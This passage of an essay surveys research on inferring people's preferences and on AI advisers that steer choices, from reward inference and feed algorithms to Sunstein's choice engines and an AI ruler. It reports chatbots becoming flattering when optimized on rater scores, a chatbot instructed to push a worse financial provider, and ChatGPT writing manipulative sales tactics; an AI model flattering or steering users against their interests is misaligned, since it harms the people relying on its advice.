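Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving in the same order. Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does not increase this distance. But even a tiny misjudgment of how much less she cares about later rewards can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. Small errors about what her actions lead to can have the same effect.

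For example, suppose a woman gives tomorrow 95 percent of the weight she gives today, but the program assumes 96 percent. The program might infer that she gets 960 points of pleasure from entering a café today and 1,000 points of pain from leaving it tomorrow. At 96 percent, the pain counts as 960 points and cancels the pleasure, so this theory fits her behavior just as well as the theory that she doesn't care about the café. At her real rate, the pain counts as only 950 points, so the visit seems to be worth 10. An assistant that planned her week using these inferred rewards and her real rate would keep sending her to the café. If the inferred pleasure and pain were both a thousand times larger, the café could outweigh everything she does care about.

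A sensible engineer would try to exclude such odd rewards, and Skalse and Abate agree that this could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They support their theory with simulated and human data.

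Skalse and Abate reply that this analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They add that its distance measure can treat a reward and its exact opposite as close if both are small. Both sides agree about the worst case but not about how much it matters. Better models of people will probably improve many estimates, but an engineer can't count on this in a particular application without checking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and faulty models, except possibly in very narrow domains. Choosing an energy tariff might be one such domain.

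A slightly wrong reward becomes more dangerous when a system is trained to maximize it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes systems trained on people's ratings, using a score that combines what users truly find acceptable with an irrelevant feature that raters also reward. Suppose a chatbot gives plain and flattering answers equally often, and the score weights true acceptability at 80 percent and flattery at 20 percent.

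| | True acceptability | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Flattering answer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |

Before training, users find 60 percent of the answers acceptable. Training hard for a higher score makes nearly every answer flattering and lowers that figure to about 50 percent, even though most of the score measured the right thing.

### Chips and salad

Recommender systems, which decide what posts and videos people see, infer wants from clicks and viewing time on a huge scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a system to a party host who refills the bowl after a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had been eating salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest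 wanted more.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Her considered self, which they call system 2, wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v to her and costs her W in time. After every item there is also a probability p that her impulsive self, system 1, moves on to the next one before she can think about leaving. Once she has had enough, impulse therefore keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which cost her time and give her nothing. This gives

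items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She can foresee all this, and she stays away if the benefit would be negative. The table shows what happens if v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

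A platform that sees users go from viewing five items to nine can't tell whether it has made them much better or much worse off. If it makes its content steadily more tempting, viewing will keep rising until users suddenly quit. In this example, viewing peaks at ten items, where the benefit is zero.

The platform in the model makes this mistake even though it cares only about its users' welfare. An independent browser plug-in that re-ranked posts by what users click on would make the same mistake. Temptation isn't always bad, because if more tempting posts are also more valuable, viewing and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

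Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the critics of the inner rational agent would question it for someone like Joe. It is more convincing for a user who keeps deleting an app and reinstalling it, because her repeated attempts to quit, like a drug user's, show that she wants to stop.

### What users say they want

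*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each. One was the first ten posts the algorithm chose, ranking them by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. The other was the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

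Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so someone who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

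A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason for the gap. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

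Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to object. X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may show people more of the kinds of posts they argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on users' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

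Ranking posts by what users say they want may have a drawback. Milli and colleagues simulated this approach by taking the roughly twenty posts each user had rated and keeping the ten with the best ratings. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side and posts hostile to the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

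This may be what users truly want, or it may be a bias that survives reflection. A survey answer is another choice made in a particular frame. Bernheim and Rangel made this point about asking people which of their choices should count. Some people also give the answer they think a researcher hopes for. Users could also rate only what they saw. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from their opponents, which may have been scarce among the twenty posts. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile posts, hostility fell a lot without increasing users' exposure to their own side. The result is attractive, but it relies partly on the researchers' view of what makes a good feed.

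Stated preferences are still useful evidence. When they conflict with engagement, as they did for political posts, a platform has a reason to stop treating engagement as proof of what people want, although the conflict doesn't show which measure is right.

### When a misaligned assistant still helps

An assistant may not need to know exactly what someone wants if it only draws up a shortlist and leaves the choice to that person. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes. Route 1 is best for her and route 3 is worst, but one time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best.

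An assistant that ranked the routes as she does would offer her routes 1 and 2, and she would still choose route 2 by mistake one time in ten. An assistant that wrongly ranked route 3 above route 2 would offer her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those, so she would always take route 1. The second assistant ranks the routes less accurately but helps her more, because its mistakes differ from hers.

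This works only if the shortlist includes her best option and leaves out the one that confuses her. If Bob likes route 2 best, the same shortlist makes him worse off. Song and colleagues define "uplift" as leaving every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone. In some cases, an assistant can achieve uplift only by varying its shortlist at random, even though it never needs to randomize to maximize total benefit.

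The result is encouraging for designers who can't personalize perfectly. But it assumes that Alice has a true ranking and that we know which of her choices are mistakes. A designer trying to build the helpful assistant deliberately would need to learn both her ranking and which choices are mistakes.

### Values instead of preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that engineers should stop representing what people care about as a ranking. A ranking can show that someone puts her career before her friends, but not whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. It records an addiction in the same way as a deep commitment. Edelman and colleagues also make the familiar objection that economists who repair a ranking by excluding some choices must rely on a view about what is good for people.

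Many AI developers instead describe values in ordinary language, such as in a list of principles for a chatbot. Edelman and colleagues consider this too loose, because a slogan can be mistaken for a value and vague principles can fail in new situations. They propose "thick models of value," which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other concerns. If a user asked for help with his health, for instance, an assistant might find out that he wanted vitality and joy, not just as many years as possible.

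Such a model would avoid some obvious mistakes. If a woman values friendship, an assistant with a good account of what friendship involves is less likely to mistake three hours of scrolling for it. Knowing a person's reasons also helps in unfamiliar situations, where a list of past choices may be of little use. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

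It also needs rules for distinguishing values from cravings and fads. These rules are normative assumptions too, although they are easier to challenge when engineers write them down. They also may not settle ordinary conflicts. Even an exact record of why Joe values both his health and small pleasures wouldn't determine which food an assistant should put on his tray.

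## AI advisers that steer choices for the user's good

An assistant could probably help Joe more with buying a car than with choosing his lunch, because many of the mistakes people make when buying cars are in arithmetic or attention. Sunstein has proposed AI systems for purchases like this, which he calls choice engines. They collect some information about a person and what she cares about, then recommend one option or a short list.

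Sunstein's *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) presents the idea as a remedy for missing information and behavioral biases. His *Brave New World?* (2024) develops it at greater length and considers engines that the law might authorize or even require. *Liberal AI* (2026) adds that such systems can respect people's dignity as well as their freedom, and draws on Mill and Hayek, both well known for defending people's freedom to choose for themselves.

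### Buying a car

This example uses invented figures but follows the steps Sunstein describes. Maria is choosing between an ordinary car that costs $28,000 and gets 25 miles per gallon, and a similar hybrid that costs $30,000 and gets 40. She tells the engine that she drives 12,000 miles a year, expects to keep the car for eight years and needs room for two children.

The engine first gives Maria information she lacks. Few people can convert miles per gallon into dollars in their heads. The hybrid would save her 180 gallons a year, or $630 at $3.50 a gallon. If the engine discounts future money by 4 percent a year, eight years of savings are worth about $4,240 today.

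The engine is also designed to correct present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to anything that happens later. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers acted as if a dollar of future fuel costs were worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would value Maria's savings at between $680 and $1,650, and would refuse to pay $2,000 extra for the hybrid. The engine counts the savings in full and recommends the hybrid. It might rank several cars as Good, Better and Best, with a short explanation, or mark just one as "Best For You."

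Maria can refuse by asking to see other cars or by ignoring the advice, and she may have good reason to. If she values the way the ordinary car drives at more than $2,240, it is the better car for her. It is hard for the engine to tell this taste apart from neglect of fuel costs, since both lead her to the same car. It could ask what she would pay for each car if gas were free, as Allcott and colleagues did in their label experiment.

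Sunstein acknowledges that this argument assumes Maria will still be the same person in eight years and that a rational person cares about her whole life. If she were a different person by then, ignoring that person's fuel bills might be selfish, but it wouldn't be a mistake about Maria's own good.

### From informing to requiring

The engine could only show Maria the running costs. It could recommend the hybrid, or make it the default by filling in the order form for her. It could also refuse to process an order for the ordinary car. Sunstein doesn't regard a plain menu of suitable options as paternalistic, and he grades other designs by how strongly they steer the user. A moderately paternalistic engine adds obstacles to choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or a question about whether she is sure. He calls these "light patterns," in contrast to the "dark patterns" that companies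 use to sign customers up for things they don't need. A highly paternalistic engine forbids the choice or makes it extremely difficult, which goes beyond a nudge.

American employers already do something similar with pensions when they enroll workers in a standard plan. Sunstein would like the default to suit each worker. He admits it may be hard to say which plan is right for a cautious 50-year-old man with two children and a $150,000 salary, but he thinks an engine could at least rule out many plans. That seems right, because a plan that charges more for the same investments is worse for everybody, just as the more expensive energy tariff was.

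So far the engine has accounted for only Maria's own interests. Sunstein suggests that it might also count externalities, such as the damage her car's emissions do to other people. Suppose the damage is $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, his illustrative figure, and that burning a gallon of gas releases about nine kilograms of it. The table compares Maria with Daniel, who drives only 5,000 miles a year.

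| | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price of the hybrid | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Fuel savings over eight years | $4,240 | $1,770 |
| Better car for the driver | Hybrid | Ordinary |
| Climate damage avoided | $1,090 | $450 |
| Better car, counting the climate | Hybrid | Hybrid |

Daniel would lose about $230 by buying the hybrid, and other people would gain about $450. An engine can reasonably show him this and prompt him to consider it, but calling the hybrid "Best For You" would mislead him. Sunstein proposes letting users see the ranking with and without externalities. He also writes in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) that engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of harm to others. Mill's harm principle permits such a requirement in Daniel's case, but it doesn't permit forcing the hybrid on Maria to lower her own fuel bills.

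### The case for personal advice

Maria and Daniel also show why personalization could matter so much. Both see the same fuel economy label, and a mandate may lead both to drive a hybrid. Allcott and colleagues found that labels often have the least effect on the people who most need them. A choice engine could concentrate on drivers who don't already consider running costs and leave the others alone.

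Sunstein applies this to fuel economy standards. The Obama administration projected $633 billion in benefits from its standards, including $529 billion in drivers' savings on fuel. A good choice engine could deliver much of these savings to the buyers who neglect fuel costs and leave the others alone.

An AI adviser can explain its recommendations and consider all parts of a purchase together. Unlike a windshield label, it can ask a car buyer whether she tows a boat. For someone comparing dozens of insurance policies, such an adviser could save many hours as well as money.

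Sunstein concedes that actual engines may fall well short of this. They may be coarse, and sort people by a few facts such as age and income. They may have biases of their own, some of them new. And their designers may want to exploit customers rather than help them. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, and it produced ten techniques, starting with showing customers an even more expensive car first. (It added some remarks about ethics, which a seller could easily ignore.)

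### How personal is the advice?

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested the first two worries in *AI Financial Advice*. They had about 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They sent these requests to GPT-5.2, changing details such as age and income to fit simulated people, and calculated what would happen over a lifetime if those people followed its advice.

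By the standards of economic theory, much of the advice was good. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly everyone invested in diversified funds. According to a Stanford GSB summary, 83 percent of the answers discussed keeping some money easily available, as a good adviser would, though only 6 percent of users had brought it up.

However, the advice also favored round numbers, told retired people to spend too little, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Economists can explain the saving advice only by assuming that customers are unusually patient. So a system built to correct present bias might push people to be too patient, which Sunstein warns has downsides.

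The model also recommended more stocks to men than to women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label alone. They also cite research in which language models were less likely than people to prefer investment A to B, B to C, and C to A. The models' preferences resembled those of young people with high incomes, so their advice can be consistent and still reflect tastes the user doesn't share.

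*One Size Fits None* (2026) is more critical, reporting that leading models based their investment recommendations mostly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate. Age, income and the date when a client would need the money made little difference. Nobody could detect this by reading one client's answer, because each answer looked sensible. This result is hard to reconcile with Choukhmane and colleagues' finding that recommended stock holdings fell with age after 45. Models may use age when they have little other information and neglect it once a client has described her attitude to risk.

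### Following advice and benefiting from it

Those studies examine the advice itself, but to learn whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure the results. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 British adults in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. For some of those seeking advice, the model also had personal details and questionnaire answers.

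Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 60 percent reported following suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the share who said they had followed personal advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

The effects on well-being were much weaker. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up there was no difference. People who got personalized advice ended up slightly better off than those who got generic advice, but no better off than the hobby group. Someone who measured only compliance would have judged the advice a clear success. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether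 advice is better than nothing, and a general measure of mood might miss benefits such as finally seeing a doctor.

Other trials also had mixed results. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships over five days. Some talked to a version that used a survey they had filled in, some to one that remembered earlier conversations, and the rest to one with no personal information. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The trial measured attitudes and reliance, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationships improved. In the month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), personalization had no effect on emotional or social health.

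At least one system designed for a specific purpose has had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app, at several universities. The app helped students maintain or increase some positive feelings, though it didn't reduce depression, anxiety or anger.

None of these trials tested a choice engine of the kind Sunstein describes, which would identify a particular person's bias and correct it. The evidence that AI advice changes what people do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it corrects their mistakes.

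### An adviser with another client

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided the difficulty of measuring well-being by giving people a choice with a correct answer. Participants decided how much to invest each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged a lower fee on each purchase and the other a lower fee at the end. If x is the amount invested each period, β the purchase fee and α the share taken at the end, the final value is

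(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 10 percent at the end, and provider B charges $5 and 2 percent. Someone who invests $100 a period keeps 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 with A and 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 with B, each multiplied by the same growth. B is better for her whatever the market does and however cautious she is. For anyone investing less than $50, A is better. (These fees are invented.)

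Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Compared with getting no advice, the share of people who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. On these figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better provider more than about 55 percent of the time to improve choices on average.

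Participants were free to ignore the chatbot in every case, but that freedom gave them little protection. Telling them that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not reduce its influence. Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people, but less effectively.

Sunstein proposes several safeguards, including updated consumer protection law, limits on hidden fees and restrictions on options that are clearly worse than others. The experiment suggests that the last of these would do more good than a disclosure notice, because a chatbot can't persuade people to buy a fund that is no longer offered. But such a rule works only where one option is plainly worse, so it wouldn't stop an adviser from steering people toward a particular career or medical treatment.

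### Persuasion that bypasses judgment

In 2010, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguished rational persuasion from nudges that exploit flaws in how people decide. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound arguments to weigh for themselves, whereas many nudges rely on inertia or a tendency to pick whatever comes first. They argue that a nudge of this kind can leave all of a person's options open and still reduce her autonomy, by which they mean her control over her own evaluation and deliberation, because her choice then partly reflects the choice architect's tactics.

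The engine persuades Maria rationally when it shows her that the hybrid will save her $630 a year. Putting the hybrid at the top of the list because people rarely scroll down exploits a flaw in how she chooses, even if the hybrid is the right car. A single conversation can combine rational persuasion with exploitation. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to have followed the advice when the model's replies had been more flattering, though this is only a correlation.

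A user also cannot always tell the difference. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, for instance about fees, and that the chatbot's seemed more persuasive. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, its arguments looked like rational persuasion but led to the wrong answer. To tell good reasons from bad ones, the user would have had to do the calculation she wanted help with.

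### Choosing as exercise

In *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay, Brendan McCord responds to *Liberal AI* with a more fundamental objection. He worries most about choice engines that work well.

Sunstein reads Mill and Hayek as making an argument about knowledge. Mill thought that people know their own circumstances far better than any official does, and Hayek thought that no central planner could gather what millions of buyers and sellers know. If that is why we should leave people alone, the case for doing so weakens as AI learns more about them. For example, an AI adviser may have a more accurate record of a person's spending than that person's own memory.

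McCord replies that this leaves out half of each thinker's argument. Mill also valued choosing because it develops the person who chooses. He wrote that our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." And much of the local knowledge Hayek described doesn't exist until people produce it by trying things and living with the results. A woman who accepts an engine's recommendations for ten years may own better cars and have better insurance, but she will have had little practice deciding what matters to her, and may no longer be able to judge when to opt out.

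Sunstein wants the engine to recommend what people would choose if they were informed and unbiased. That requires a definition of "unbiased," and McCord also thinks that in practice the engine will supply it. He expects its recommendations to then shape what people want, so that it appears to serve them better as their wants come to match its model of them. He calls this "constitutional drift." Satisfaction surveys and opt-out rates wouldn't detect it, because users whose standards have shifted will be satisfied.

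The car example shows how easily a designer's assumption can become the user's standard. The engine recommended the ordinary car to Daniel because his fuel savings came to $1,770, but that figure assumes a discount rate of 4 percent. Without discounting, the savings would be $2,100 and the engine would recommend the hybrid. Daniel would probably never notice the setting, but whether he is biased or sensible depends on it, and the right rate can't be found by arithmetic.

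Still, McCord's first argument applies much better to some decisions than to others. Maria doesn't become wiser by converting miles per gallon into dollars. People have long left such work to mechanics and accountants, which gives them more time for decisions they care about. Deciding how much to sacrifice for her children's comfort is closer to what Mill had in mind. An engine that does the sums and leaves that decision to her takes away very little of her practice in making choices.

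### Does relying on AI weaken judgment?

McCord cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence of lost ability, but only one, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, measures it. High-school students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students who had no AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. The experiment also tested a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Students who used that version scored even higher on the practice problems and did about as well on the exam as students who had no AI. McCord omits this result, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on the chatbot's design.

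The second study, by Joel Becker and colleagues, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025. McCord writes that the programmers believed they were 24 percent faster, but that was their forecast, and afterward they estimated 20 percent. They were badly wrong both times, but the study measured their speed with AI, not whether they had become worse at working without it. In the third study, people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done with its help. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to notice bad advice, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

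In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations each.

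The last result only loosely fits McCord's argument. The researchers asked people how competent they felt and didn't test what they could do. The difference hadn't appeared at the end of the break, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, which is quite different from letting it choose for them.

McCord's claim is about what happens over a decade, but these experiments lasted weeks or months and mostly involved tasks with right answers. A teacher can test whether students have forgotten their algebra, but there is no comparable test of whether people know what they want from a career.

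### Tools that teach and tools that users configure

One way to answer McCord is to make a choice engine work more like the hint-giving tutor. It could ask Maria to estimate her fuel costs before showing her the figure, or have her pick a car first and then point out what she overlooked, so that she gets practice as well as advice. This would take her longer, though, and many customers would prefer a competitor that just gave them the answer. Teaching also helps more with decisions people make often, since someone who buys a car every eight years will have forgotten most of the lesson by the next time.

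People could also learn to ask better questions. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced users' own requests with a detailed prompt that described their finances and asked for lifetime planning in their best interest, the advice relied less on crude rules and spread spending more evenly over time. An engine could collect those details itself, which would help people who don't know what to mention.

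Another answer is to let users set the standard. Daniel's engine could show him the discount rate and the weights on safety and the climate, explain each in a sentence, and let him change them. This responds to the worry about drift, because he could see and control the assumptions that decide the result. Sunstein has a related idea, in which users choose between a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" engine. But he also suggests that AI might assign people to one or the other by predicting what they would choose if informed and unbiased. The AI would then be applying its own standard again, and the evidence on defaults suggests that most people would keep the engine they were assigned.

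Settings also don't help much when a person disagrees with himself. At the mirror, Joe might tell his engine to recommend fruit and hide the cake, then want to turn that off at the counter. If he can do so with one tap, the setting is only a reminder, but if he has to wait a day, it overrides what he wants now in favor of what he wanted earlier. Some people would gladly accept that, like gamblers who sign a register that bars them from casinos, but Joe has to decide for himself whether he would.

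## An AI ruler that corrects citizens' mistakes

Joe can switch off his engine, and Daniel can buy the ordinary car whatever his engine recommends. Suppose instead that a government gives a sincere and very capable AI the power to set defaults, taxes and rules for everyone, and tells it to correct citizens' mistakes about their own good. This AI would be close to the benevolent planner whom welfare economists have long advised.

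### The best case for the ruler

Many objections to paternalism are objections to officials, who want to keep their jobs, listen to lobbyists and have biases of their own. An AI ruler whose only goal is for citizens to do well would have no career to protect. It could know far more than any ministry and move every household to its cheapest energy tariff each month. It could also treat citizens differently from one another, such as by showing a fuel economy label only to drivers the label would help.

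The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, make an argument that applies even to such a ruler. Setting aside officials' motives and biases, they argue that policymakers could not know enough to make people better off by those people's own standards. They borrow the argument from Hayek, who was responding to socialists who thought that a planner with all the relevant knowledge could design an efficient economy. Hayek replied that this assumed the problem away, since no planner could gather that knowledge.

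Calling an AI "very capable" could assume the problem away in the same way, so it helps to look at what the ruler would need to know.

### What more data could supply

According to Rizzo and Whitman, the ruler must know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, what people already do to control their biases, how different biases interact, how its policies will affect people's self-control, and how all of this varies from person to person.

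More data would probably help most with the variation among people. Suppose an official taxes potato chips to protect people who eat too many. No single rate will suit everybody, and to find the least bad one, the official has to know how many people have poor self-control, how much they like chips and how strongly they respond to prices. Heavy drinkers, for example, respond less to prices than moderate drinkers do, so an alcohol tax can have less effect on the people it is meant to help. Rizzo and Whitman considered a separate rate for each person and dismissed it as impractical, but an AI with everyone's shopping records might be able to set such rates.

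An AI could also learn how people handle their own weaknesses. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who takes a route home that avoids the bar because he tends to drink away his pay. Someone else eats dessert only on special occasions. A researcher who saw her at a birthday party might conclude that she has no self-control, and a policy based on that conclusion would correct a problem she has already solved. An AI would avoid this mistake, but only by watching her all year. Rizzo and Whitman (2019), in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, stress that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. This is a serious obstacle for an official who relies on a questionnaire, but less of one for a system that learns from behavior.

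Biases can also offset each other. A smoker may care too little about his future health but overestimate the danger of cigarettes, and he may end up smoking less than he would with neither bias. An official who knew only about the first bias would push him to smoke even less, moving him further from what he would choose without either bias. An AI could try to estimate both biases together, but many combinations of wants and biases can fit the same behavior, so it would need extra assumptions to tell them apart.

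The ruler's own policies will change some of what it is trying to measure. In one study, researchers invited students to take a late-night test of their mental abilities. Students who weren't offered money overcame their reluctance by deciding that the test was important. Students who were going to get $20 didn't do this, so the payment seems to have replaced some of their own motivation. If outside help often has this effect, citizens will seem to need more correction the longer the ruler corrects them, apart from any judgment they lose by relying on it. An AI could run trials to measure this, but it would have to wait a long time to learn the long-run effects.

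### What more data could not supply

A bias is the gap between what a person does and what she truly prefers, so nobody can measure it without first settling what she truly prefers. Suppose a woman would rather have $100 in two years than $85 in one, but a year later she takes the $85 at once. Rizzo and Whitman explain this with two discount factors. When both dates are in the future, she values a dollar at the later date as much as 90 cents a year earlier, so the $100 is worth $90 to her, more than the $85. When the earlier date is today, she uses 80 cents, so the $100 is worth only $80. The ruler could make her consistent by having her always use 90 cents or always use 80.

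More data makes the choice harder, because most people have more than two discount factors. A person might use 0.70 between this year and next, 0.80 between the second year and the third, 0.90 between the fifth and the sixth, and 0.98 between the tenth and the eleventh. A perfect record of her choices would give the ruler all these numbers but no reason to prefer one. Depending on which it picked, it might have to tax fatty food in a restaurant and subsidize the same food for a wedding a year away.

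Planners usually favor people's more patient preferences. But in studies that Rizzo and Whitman cite, people who looked back over longer periods regretted their indulgences less and their missed pleasures more.

Where people do have settled preferences, knowing them well makes it easier to choose for them. The economist Joel Waldfogel found that people got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts. Rizzo and Whitman treat this as a warning to officials, who know citizens less well than their friends do. However, people did not clearly choose better for themselves than their partners did for them, and the same may be true of grandparents. An AI that knew a woman as well as her husband does might be just as good at choosing her clothes.

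*Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism* (Whitman and Rizzo, 2021) describes preferences as settled in some regions and unsettled in others, which fits Joe. A perfectly informed ruler would know not to give him a stale biscuit, and would know there is nothing more to find out about whether he prefers cake or fruit.

Sunstein's Hayekian behavioral economics was partly an attempt to show that planners can overcome the knowledge problem. Rizzo and Whitman disagree in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*. A capable AI would make Sunstein's case much stronger by helping planners learn how people differ and what they already do for themselves, but it wouldn't help planners decide which of two conflicting preferences to trust.

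Better knowledge also weakens the case for nudging people instead of ordering them. Rizzo and Whitman remark that an official who knew the right product for someone could order him to buy it and wouldn't need a frightening story to steer him toward it. An AI ruler that is confident in its knowledge has the same reason to replace nudges with mandates.

### Would an AI repeat officials' mistakes?

The economist Edward Glaeser thinks that evidence of human error should make people trust governments less. In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), he starts from the idea that people make fewer mistakes when they have a strong reason to get things right, and more when somebody profits from misleading them. He then builds three simple models in which governments tend to make worse decisions than consumers.

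In one of them, a person is considering something like smoking, which does her more harm than good but may not seem to. She can make an effort to learn the truth, and she stops when she expects to gain too little to justify more effort. An official who decides for her makes the same calculation but cares less about her welfare. If he cares a tenth as much as she does, he has a tenth of her incentive to find out. This argument doesn't carry over to a sincere AI, which cares about her welfare by assumption and can think with little effort. Glaeser grants that a government might also have better ways of learning, and that it can spread the effort over many people. The AI should do better than she would on factual questions, such as what smoking does to the lungs, but no amount of effort will let it determine which discount factor is right.

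Another model concerns companies that profit from people's errors. Glaeser argues that it is cheaper to persuade a few officials than millions of consumers. As evidence, he notes that the American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while Pfizer alone later spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a single year. These figures show what companies spent, but not how much it costs to change a mind. The argument applies well to an AI ruler, which would be a single target because it decides for everyone. A company that managed to influence its training data or instructions could change every citizen's defaults at once, even if the AI remained sincere.

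In Glaeser's remaining model, voters have little incentive to study a question. Even a voter who thought she had a 5 percent chance of deciding an election, which is usually far too high, would have only a twentieth of the incentive she has when choosing for herself. This matters if citizens vote on what the ruler should count as welfare. A common rule protects the uninformed from their own mistakes when most voters are well informed, but it imposes the majority's mistake on everyone when most are wrong.

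A single AI creates a similar risk without any election. Suppose 30 percent of citizens would get a typical question wrong by themselves, while the AI gets only 10 percent of questions wrong. The AI makes fewer mistakes overall, but each one applies to everyone, so there may be nobody who chose better to compare with. When citizens decide separately, those who choose badly can see how the majority who choose well are doing.

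The law review article *Expert Paternalism* defends experts on the grounds that they decide better than laypeople even when they have similar biases. That is probably true of an AI advising on medicine or investments. But an AI can know a great deal about pensions without knowing how much a particular woman wants to enjoy her thirties.

### A target that is too high

Suppose a citizen saves 4 percent of her pay. By her own standards the best rate is 6 percent, but the ruler believes it is 10 percent. This is misspecified welfare, a planner's sincere but wrong description of what is good for people. Let her loss be the square of the distance between her saving rate and 6 percent, so that being twice as far off is four times as bad.

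| She saves | True loss | Loss as the ruler calculates it |
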